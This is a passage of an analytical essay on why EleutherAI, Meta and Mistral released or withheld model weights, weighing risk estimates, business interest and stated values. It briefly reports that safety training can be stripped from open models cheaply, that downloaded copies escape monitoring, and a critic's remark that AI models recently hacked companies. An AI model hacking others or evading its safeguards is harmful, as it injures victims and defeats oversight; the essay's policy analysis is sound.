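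The three premises don't address the argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019. If publishing GPT-2 against OpenAI's wishes would have weakened a norm of caution, publishing a copy of GPT-3 might do so too. EleutherAI may have thought the cases were different because OpenAI was now selling access. The post says that large companies give up little by charging for a hosted model and can then claim to have contributed to safety, and it calls this security theatre.

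### What EleutherAI published

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, in 2021. In 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion. It released no model as large as GPT-3 in this period. Black and colleagues believed that GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest model of its type with public weights. By their count it was the thirteenth largest overall, and some closed models had more than 500 billion parameters.

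Besides weights, the group published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and its training and evaluation code. For GPT-NeoX-20B, it also released copies of the model saved after every thousand steps of training, so that others could study how abilities develop. The licence was permissive. These releases are what one would expect from people who cared about scientific norms. Of the four tests, EleutherAI most clearly passes the one about consistency with stated values.

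The test of cost is less informative for EleutherAI because it had no paid product that a free model could undercut, and donors supplied the computing. Releasing models therefore never cost the group enough to show what it would sacrifice for openness. The group did gain standing from its releases, and Biderman told the Senate that three of its models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world.

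EleutherAI promised to withhold models if the danger rose. In the post, the group said it would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be nearly 6,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the promise was easy to make. Still, it suggests that openness had a limit for the group, as does the warning by Black and colleagues that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

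EleutherAI's stated estimate of the harm was lower than that of the developers who withheld their models. Black and colleagues say they disagree with the "prevailing wisdom" about the harms of public access. They argue that companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. Although this argument is about power, it is also a prediction about who will do harm. The evidence fits a developer that had an unusually low estimate of the risk and also valued open science better than it fits one that shared the common estimate and released its models on principle.

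### Fear of AI and fear of a release

EleutherAI took the risk of an AI catastrophe very seriously. It can still be called optimistic, because how much danger one release adds is a separate question from how dangerous AI is in general.

Suppose one developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and thinks that releasing its model would lower this to 49.9% by helping safety research. Another puts the chance at 1% and thinks a release would raise it to 1.1%. On these figures alone, the first should release and the second should withhold, although the first is far more frightened of AI. The unilateralist's curse comes from errors in estimating how much a release would change the risk, which the first developer puts at −0.1 percentage points and the second at +0.1. A developer that releases its model may therefore sincerely fear AI and still have underestimated the harm of release. A company's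 warning about extinction also doesn't show that it is right to keep its weights private.

The general estimate of AI risk still affects how much a release matters. If a release changes the risk by one hundredth of its current level, that is half a percentage point when the risk is 50% and a hundredth of a point when it is 1%. Someone who fears AI greatly therefore has more reason to get the direction of the change right. For EleutherAI, the direction depended on whether its models would help safety researchers more than they sped up progress towards dangerous AI. Black and colleagues thought the models would do little to speed up progress, because the most aggressive developers already had better ones and everyone knew that scaling worked. The argument is reasonable, but it weighs two small and uncertain effects against each other, and different groups could easily reach opposite answers.

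Leahy has since become a prominent campaigner against advanced AI. According to Wikipedia's article *Connor Leahy*, he led the safety company Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. His later career makes it more likely that the fear in EleutherAI's 2021 post was sincere, at least on his part, but it is little evidence of whether releasing a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022 was a mistake. Someone could approve of that release and oppose publishing a far more capable model today without any change in values, because the marginal risk is different.

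## Meta, from Llama to Muse

EleutherAI had no product that a free model could undercut, so its releases never tested whether it would put openness ahead of money. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a better test because its policy on weights has changed since 2023, while its commercial position in AI has changed a great deal. It published the weights of its leading language models until 2025 and launched a closed model in April 2026. Since August 2026 it has published the weights of some models and kept its best one closed.

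| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | for approved researchers, then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | open |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | open |

### The first Llama models

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within about a week someone had posted the files online for anyone to download. This kind of restriction, which Grover's creators had also used, fails as soon as one recipient shares the weights.

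In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and allowed commercial use, except that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. This restriction affected only Meta's largest rivals and had no obvious safety purpose.

Part of Meta's case for releasing Llama 2 was that the model was weak. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that the models it was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid". This was a low estimate of the harm, but it could stop being accurate as models improved.

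Meta did withhold a different model that summer, Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. It announced Voicebox in June 2023 but kept the model and its code private because people might misuse them. Voicebox was not central to Meta's business, so commercial motives don't easily explain the decision. Of everything Meta did in these years, this is the best evidence that its estimate of harm could stop a release, though Meta also had little to gain from publishing Voicebox.

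Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that the same might happen to a language model. He said Meta had not committed to opening everything it built, and would keep a model closed if its abilities changed in a way that made opening it irresponsible.

### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg called it the first open model at the frontier and explained his reasons in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

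Much of the letter is about how harmful open models will be. Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from intentional harm. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because many outsiders could scrutinise them. He thought large institutions could limit deliberate misuse by smaller bad actors, because they could run the same models with more computing power. He also argued that keeping models closed would deprive start-ups, universities and small businesses of them without stopping China, because America's adversaries were good at espionage and could steal the models.

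These arguments all support a low estimate of marginal risk, but each covers only part of the danger. Outsiders may find a fault in a model, but anyone who wants the faulty version can keep it. Greater computing power is more obviously useful for defending software than for stopping a pathogen. The point about espionage applies to a state that can steal weights, but not to a fraudster who can't.

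The argument about China came up again within months, when Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. Meta replied that its acceptable use policy forbade this. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* objected that Meta could not enforce the policy on people who already had the weights. In one study, researchers had removed Llama 2's safety training for $200, and people could download copies that others had already altered. Meta's own researchers had found that Llama 3 could automate moderately persuasive phishing, and they expected those who deployed it to add guardrails.

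Meta also told Reuters that one outdated American model made no real difference to a country already investing heavily in AI. This claim about marginal risk is reasonable for the Chinese state, but it doesn't address Transformer's other examples, which include criminals who use altered copies of Llama 2 to write malicious code.

Zuckerberg also appealed to a value, writing that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". LWN.net, a news site about free software, quoted the passage in *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

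Finally, Zuckerberg explained why release was good for Meta. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away cost it little revenue. It also did not want to depend on a rival's platform again. Zuckerberg traced much of his support for openness to his experience of building services on Apple's closed system (Shibu, 2024).

Zuckerberg was probably frank about Meta's interests because he wanted developers to believe that it would keep publishing models. But his reasons also imply that Meta might stop if it started to sell access to its models, because release would then cost it money. In 2024 that had not happened, and he could say that release did little harm, served a value and helped Meta. Since all three reasons supported it, Llama 3.1's release is poor evidence about which of them Meta needed.

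### Yann LeCun's optimism

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the company's clearest optimist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio came to believe that AI might threaten humanity's survival. In June 2023 LeCun called such fears "preposterously ridiculous". That October he told the Financial Times that the debate was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of a threat to humanity was "complete B.S."

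LeCun passes the first test because he clearly stated a lower risk than his peers did. He believed that language models were far less capable than they seemed and that engineers could design more capable systems to be safe. He also worried about concentrated power, and warned in 2023 that alarm about AI would help a few companies take control of it. But because he thought the danger was tiny, he never had to say how much danger he would accept to prevent that. His estimate was also about AI in general, so someone who shared it could still worry about phishing or fake images made with an open model.

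In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta to found a company that would build systems that learn how the physical world works. He left because he thought language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence and Meta was putting ever more money into them, not because he had become more worried about AI. His departure did not cause Meta's retreat from openness, which had begun some months earlier.

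### What Meta said it would not release

In February 2025 Meta described open sourcing AI as "not optional", according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky to release*. The same month, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set limits on open sourcing. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta would classify a model as high risk if it gave someone significant help towards carrying out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. It would not release such a model unless it could reduce the risk to moderate. It would classify a model as critical risk if the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta would then stop developing the model until it found adequate safeguards. Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of testing was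 too immature, and it left the decision to senior managers advised by experts.

The critical threshold was hard to reach. If two developers had equally dangerous models, neither model would uniquely enable an attack, because the attacker could use the other.

Meta replaced these rules on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the same three levels with different instructions:

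| Risk before safeguards | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |

The new instructions are weaker than the 2025 version, but by less than their wording suggests. The 2025 version also told Meta to reduce a high risk to moderate, and apparently allowed release after that. In other respects the rules became stricter. A model now counts as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and Meta now tests for loss of human control over AI.

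Meta also changed its baseline. In 2025 it considered only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools, which presumably included existing AI models. The 2026 baseline is what people could do with existing tools but *without* general-purpose AI. Under the old rule, each open model made the next one look safer, which the new rule largely prevents.

For open-weight releases, the 2026 framework requires Meta to assume that attackers can retrain the model, and to train the model further in the dangerous field to see how capable it could become. These rules make it much harder for a high-risk model to qualify for open release than for release through a hosted service.

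### The turn towards closed models

Zuckerberg had begun to prepare people for closed models in July 2025. In a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced.

On a call with investors the same day, he said that Meta's thinking had not changed much and that he expected the company to keep publishing models. But he also gave two reasons unrelated to safety for keeping some of them closed: the largest models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and publishing them might mainly help competitors.

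By then Meta's position had worsened. Llama 4 had disappointed users, and critics alleged that its training data contained the answers to benchmark tests. A former Meta executive denied this in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). According to *Life After Llama*, Meta spent $14.3 billion in June 2025 on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. It then offered new staff pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. After spending so much to catch up, Meta had an obvious reason not to give its rivals the results.

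Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory, in April 2026 but did not release its weights. The decision worried developers who had built their products on Llama. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models.

There was also a safety reason for keeping this model closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* could not rule out that an unprotected Muse Spark would materially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and classified it as high risk before safeguards. Meta then trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over time. In a test, the protected system refused 98% of requests about biological threats; the framework's minimum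 is 80%. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

That conclusion holds only while Meta runs the model, because anyone with the weights could avoid the monitoring and remove the refusals. So under Meta's own rules, the evidence that justified hosting Muse Spark would not have justified publishing its weights. Meta's conduct in April fits the second test, because Meta withheld the weights after its estimate of the harm had risen.

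The researchers also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the steps that usually hold attackers back. On biological threats, the strongest open model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark scored 50.0. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. Anyone who took existing open models as the baseline could have argued that publishing Muse Spark would add little danger, at least in biology. Meta did not use that argument to open the model in April. This suggests that it took the stricter baseline seriously, but the evidence is weak because Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed.

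### "The Future is for Everyone"

In July 2026 Meta opened an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through an API, which lets their software use the hosted model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes the change, and Fortune quotes Zuckerberg promising strong models "at very low cost". Meta was in effect starting to sell access to its models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business.

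Meta nevertheless returned to releasing open weights on 10 August. It published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a personal computer, and promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg defended the policy in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*.

He mainly argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. If only one person had a superhuman ability to hack, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, defenders would use it to repair their systems. He points out that Hugging Face relied on open models when it dealt with a recent security incident.

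Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology, where he admits that there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants new treatments approved faster. He writes that developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. This suits a hosted model much better than an open one, since developers can't change weights that people have already downloaded.

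Unlike LeCun, he doesn't dismiss the danger of losing control of AI. He describes how a self-improving system could end up with more effective computing power than everyone else combined. His remedy is for several developers to reach that stage at about the same time, and for people to direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals. This remedy depends more on who owns the computers than on who has a copy of the weights.

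By his own account, Zuckerberg is closer to an optimistic outlier than to a principled dissenter, who would accept the other developers' estimate of, say, the biological risk and release anyway. He argues that this risk is lower than they think, and says he would change course if the evidence went against him. He told Axios, in the interview behind its article *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others talk about. His argument about power is also largely a prediction about which future would be more dangerous.

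### Access and control

The fourth test is whether a developer's other choices follow from the value it cites. Zuckerberg wants everybody to have superintelligence, but he expects most people to get it from Meta, as a personal agent that the company hosts and offers free to billions. In the essay, he mentions open models mainly as one part of a wider policy, and he promises to release only "some" of them.

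A free hosted agent would give people access to a powerful model without giving them control over it. Meta promises a private mode in which it could not see what users do, but the company could still change the model or switch it off. Someone who mainly wanted to disperse control over AI would therefore want the best model's weights to be public. If the aim is only to let everyone benefit, a cheap service may be enough.

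Zuckerberg's other proposals are also mixed evidence. He supports export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories, so he wants to disperse power mostly within America and its allies. He defends distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a company that has fallen behind has much to gain from that. But he opposes restrictions on foreign open models, even though they compete directly with Meta's. A company that cared only about market share would probably have welcomed such restrictions.

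Zuckerberg's critics disagreed about what was wrong with the essay. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, who noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI is important. But he thought that if everyone came to use Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open.

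Zuckerberg's essay offers an answer to Lane, since he says he wants several leading developers whose models have different values and can check one another. This is a weaker answer to Aguirre, because competing systems can keep each other in check only if somebody controls most of them, and Aguirre doubts that anybody will.

### The board's new role

Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Under the April framework, the decision had belonged to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk.

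Requiring a second approval can prevent many mistaken releases. In the main example of the unilateralist's curse, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. If a second agent with independent errors had to agree, the two would wrongly go ahead only 2.5% of the time (0.159 squared).

Meta's board will do much worse than that, because it will tend to make the same errors as management. The directors will mostly see evidence prepared by Meta's staff, and Zuckerberg controls the company. They also share Meta's private interest, and they are checking a model against criteria, which is a narrower task than asking whether the world would be better off if Meta published it. The board's new role also began awkwardly, because Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 on the same day that Zuckerberg announced the role. Even so, a board that can refuse a release is better than none, and Zuckerberg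 urged other developers to copy the arrangement.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta kept its promise on 15 October 2026 by releasing Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two powerful desktop computers. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders would be able to modify it. Meta said that the model had passed release criteria drawn from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

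Extra safety training will stop some casual misuse, but it is harder to tell how dangerous the model is without it. Version 1.2 is a later model in the same series as the original Muse Spark, which Meta had classified six months earlier as high risk before safeguards. Meta may have found a way to remove dangerous knowledge or make it hard to restore, or further tests may have shown that the original assessment was too pessimistic. Either would be a good reason to publish. A worse reason would be that Meta considered a dangerous model acceptable because others had already published similar ones, since the April framework had moved away from using existing models as a baseline.

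Other developers had published strong models. The Indian Express noted that three Chinese open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, beat Muse Spark Open on a test of how well AI agents complete coding tasks. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test and Kimi K3 scored 85, by Meta's own figures, although Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

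In 2024 Meta claimed that Llama 3.1 offered a level of ability that no other open-weight model had reached, but in October 2026 it was following other releasers. If the Chinese releases were a mistake, Muse Spark Open added less to the harm than they did. Its release is therefore weaker evidence that Meta was unusually optimistic about risk than the release of Llama 3.1 was, even though Muse Spark Open is far more capable.

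The release also cost Meta little, which matters for the third test. Customers who wanted a strong free model could already download one from China, so Meta probably lost few sales by offering another. Meta kept its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, closed, so customers can use them only through its services. Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

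TechCentral.ie contrasts Meta's own secrecy with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. A fair defence of Meta is that the most dangerous scenario in his August essay is leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them "for themselves", and Meta lets the public use Muse Wonder. But OpenAI and Anthropic also let the public use most of their models, so on this reading his objection to closed developers is much weaker.

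### A principle, a risk estimate or a business case

Zuckerberg objected to concentrated power both in 2024, when Meta was publishing its best models, and in 2026, when it was not. Since his view didn't change, it can't explain why Meta's policy did, though it may help explain why Meta publishes any models at all. Meta didn't clearly break its word when it kept Muse Spark closed, because Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that he might not release every model openly.

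Changing estimates of risk explain part of Meta's record. In 2023 Meta's leaders described its models as too weak to do much harm. By April 2026 its researchers considered one of its models high risk, and Meta withheld the weights. The return to open weights is harder to explain this way. The models kept improving between April and October, so Meta would have needed better safeguards or new evidence to lower its estimate of the risk. The August essay offered general arguments for optimism, and its discussion of biology relied on the rarity of past attacks, which Meta's researchers already knew about in April.

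The business case fits both changes. When Meta did not sell access to its models, it lost little by giving them away, and it wanted to stop rivals from controlling the technology. Once it had paid billions for a new laboratory and begun to offer its models through an API, it had a business reason to keep the weights of its best model private. Releasing older or smaller models could still attract developers. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and distinguish itself from closed rivals. It adds that openness gave Meta a political argument for support, as Chinese developers came uncomfortably close to matching the best American models.

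The licences support this reading, since Meta sets tighter terms for its more valuable models. It published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use the model commercially. Muse Spark Open is more restricted. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to the model through an API. Muse Wonder is closed.

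More valuable models are usually more dangerous, so a cautious developer might follow a similar pattern. But caution doesn't explain the revenue limit. A hosting company with $30 million in revenue is no more likely to help a terrorist than one with $10 million, and it can probably afford better monitoring. The limit makes sense as a way to stop large competitors from taking Meta's sales by selling its own model.

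Private interest therefore best explains when Meta opens its models and which ones. Its leaders may still be sincere about power and concerned about risk. Meta resembles the mixed developer described earlier, which had no single real motive. Voicebox suggests that a high enough estimate of harm can stop a release when little money is at stake. Muse Wonder can't show whether this is also true when a lot of money is at stake, because safety and profit are both reasons to keep it closed.

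## Mistral and the case for European independence

Mistral, a Paris company that Arthur Mensch and two other researchers founded in 2023, objects, as Meta does, to a few firms controlling AI. Mensch, its chief executive, adds that those firms are American, so Europe would come to depend on the United States. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, but it withheld those of its flagship model for part of 2024.

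### Mensch on the dangers of AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that measures against misuse and loss of control have time to catch up. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him. Mensch answered "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. He also told CNBC that the American safety debate was "a cover for the negligence" of his competitors (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

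Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* quotes Mensch as saying on French radio on 8 October that the idea of AI destroying humanity means nothing and is not the major risk today. He sees the main risk as concentration, with two or three companies exporting a technology that creates most of the world's growth. He has long been sceptical of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of it was about creating God and that he was an atheist.

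He clearly meets the first criterion for an optimistic outlier, since he states a lower risk than his peers, but he takes some dangers seriously. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* reports his view that AI agents become hard to predict when companies give them many tools and let them act alone, and that companies must monitor and contain them. In ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he blames recent incidents on poor design and supervision, and says that AI is still software, which its operators can switch off.

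These remedies all depend on the operator, and anyone who downloads an open model becomes its operator. A bank can monitor its own copy and switch it off, but nobody can do the same to a fraudster's copy. Mensch's argument is therefore more reassuring about hosted models than about the open ones his company releases.

Mensch also says that companies that have spent heavily on AI want to limit competition, which gives them a reason to claim that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to deploy. That may be true of some. Mistral has the opposite interest, because a company that is behind loses more from a general slowdown than the leaders do, but neither interest is evidence about how dangerous the models are.

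### Applications, models and the AI Act

In late 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Mensch argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. He compared a model to the programming language C, which nobody restricts even though people can write malware in it.

This argument works well for ordinary products. A regulator can test whether a medical assistant gives safe advice, but can't test a general model for every possible use. The argument works less well for deliberate misuse, because criminals don't submit their applications for approval. A capable model also supplies some of the skill its user lacks, whereas a programming language gives little help to someone who can't program. The proposal would also have suited Mistral, since it would have left most of the legal duties to Mistral's customers.

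The final Act regulated both applications and models. Mistral later accepted some responsibility for models as well. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. In 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Mistral's newest flagship, Large 4. The Act relaxes some duties for freely licensed models, but not for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Mistral's documents do not state how the model is classified, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters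 at a time, so it would cross the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report, which may settle the matter (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*).

### The closed flagship of 2024

Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a bare download link. Its terms for later models have varied:

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
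| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | open, Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | closed |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | open weights, research licence |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | open, Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | open, Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | open weights, but hosting businesses need a separate licence |

Mistral ranked the first Mistral Large second only to GPT-4 among models publicly available through an API, according to *Mistral Large*, a summary on DAIR.AI's teaching site. The company then published the weights of Large 2 under a research licence that did not cover commercial use. It later released the whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, according to IntuitionLabs.

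Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for the closed period. Mensch had just been arguing that models were the wrong thing to regulate. The research licence on Large 2 mainly stopped honest businesses from using the model without paying, since a criminal could download the files and ignore the terms.

Mistral's market position explains the change better. In early 2024 it had a model that customers would pay for and could not easily replace. By December 2025 Chinese developers were giving away strong models, so Mistral had less to lose by publishing its own.

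The closed period also limits how highly Mistral can have valued openness. It apparently expected little harm and said that it valued openness, so C + O in the earlier sum was probably positive. It withheld the weights anyway, so its private interest, I, must have been negative and large enough to outweigh them. But Mistral was less than a year old, and a company that sincerely believed in openness might have done the same to survive.

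### What Mistral released in October 2026

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October through its own service. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the date for the weights, but Mistral released them on the 29th. Before then, *Mistral Large 4* (Le Recul, 2026) noted that Mistral was calling the model open-weight while its documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon".

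Mistral's licence for Large 4 lets people use, alter and share the model, including commercially. But a company that sells access to hosted models, directly or through an affiliate, needs Mistral's permission for every commercial use of the model. Cornelißen notes that this rule has no revenue threshold and also affects European hosts, whereas Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement only once a company's group revenue reaches $20 million.

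This exception matters because few organisations can run Large 4 themselves. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. Many customers will therefore have to rent the model from a host, which under the licence must be Mistral or a company it has approved.

Mistral's published safety testing is mostly about refusals. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber-related prompts from three public test sets. It measured 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so what the model can do without them matters more for an open release.

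Mistral also warned that Large 4 might make real attacks easier. SecurityLab's *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (2026) reports that the company noticed this risk after the preview, although the model had refused the attempts to attack live targets that Mistral saw while monitoring requests. Mistral can't monitor the copies people have since downloaded. It says it will strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that people who run the weights themselves will benefit only if they install a newer version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

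On the second test, Mistral had some new evidence of danger and released the weights within three weeks. It also made the model more capable during that time. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that extra training raised the model's score on a test of coding agents from 28% to 41%.

Mistral is preparing a specialised version of its model for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It will offer this version only to vetted partners, who may use it only on their own systems or with the owner's consent. This suggests that Mistral thinks some capabilities are too risky to publish, though a product reserved for large customers is also easier to charge for. The restriction gives less protection if outsiders can easily train a similar version from the public weights.

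Mistral's best defence is that releasing Large 4 added little risk beyond that of models already available. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of cyber skills, while two Chinese open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 56% and 57%, so an attacker who wanted an open model already had better ones. Large 4 is also far from the closed frontier. Cornelißen gives it 26 points on a general index that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59. Mistral therefore counts as a releaser only in a loose sense. The release of Large 4 is weak evidence that Mistral is unusually optimistic, and Mensch's statements are much stronger evidence.

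Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, defended the release on principle. "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," he said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He conceded that once a model is out it is "impossible to contain access". This is the closest anyone at Mistral comes to principled dissent, because he admits a drawback and still wants the weights to be public. But he doesn't say how much harm he would accept, so he may just expect the harm to be small.

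### Who benefits from European independence

Open weights and European independence are separate aims. The closed Mistral Large already gave Europeans an alternative to American suppliers. A German company can also avoid depending on an American host by downloading a Chinese model. Open weights add protection against the supplier itself, because neither Mistral nor a government can take back files a customer already has. That protection disperses power, and people outside Europe get it too.

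Mensch's case for a European developer is partly economic. He told France Inter that if Europe doesn't produce this technology, it will have to import it. If revenue moves from California to Paris, Europe gains what America loses, and the world as a whole may be no better off unless the move also brings something else, such as more competition or a lower chance that one government can cut off everyone's access. But any harm from misuse could fall on people anywhere.

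Mistral also sells independence. In its announcement, the company says it is "defining the sovereign AI category". It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to news.at. Mensch may sincerely believe that Europe needs its own AI, but his company profits when governments and businesses agree with him.

Mistral's hosting rule requires European cloud providers to ask permission before selling Large 4. Here the company's commercial interest conflicts with European independence. A company that put independence first could have let these providers sell the model freely, which would have given customers more European suppliers. Mistral's best reply is that it needs the income to train its next model, and that without Mistral there might be no European developer to depend on. This is reasonable, but the same argument would justify almost any restriction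 that made Mistral money.

Other choices by Mistral also leave European independence incomplete. It trained Large 4 in European data centres but on Nvidia's chips, and it offers the model through Microsoft's cloud as well as its own. Samsung led the September investment. A company of Mistral's size may not be able to avoid these compromises, but it had more choice about whether to publish its training data and code. The European Open Source AI Index found neither for Large 3. If Mistral withheld the weights of its next model, Europeans could keep using and adapting Large 3, but they couldn't rebuild it from scratch.

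Some evidence suggests that Mistral values openness beyond Europe. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Palantir and others in an open letter urging the United States to build an open AI ecosystem. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes the letter's argument that competition keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". A company that cared only about Europe's position would have had little reason to ask America for more open models. But Mistral benefits if governments view open weights favorably, so it also had a self-interested reason to sign.

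Mensch calls himself an optimist, but he was already one in 2024, when Mistral kept its best model closed. Optimism therefore can't explain the changes in policy, and private interest explains them better. Mensch told France Inter that Mistral was a few months from catching up with the American leaders. If it does catch up, it will again have a model that customers can't easily replace, and publishing the weights would then cost it far more than publishing Large 4 did.

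## DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai

By the time Mistral released Large 4, people could already download stronger models from China. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Mozilla's finding that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Chinese companies now make many of the decisions to which the unilateralist's curse could apply.

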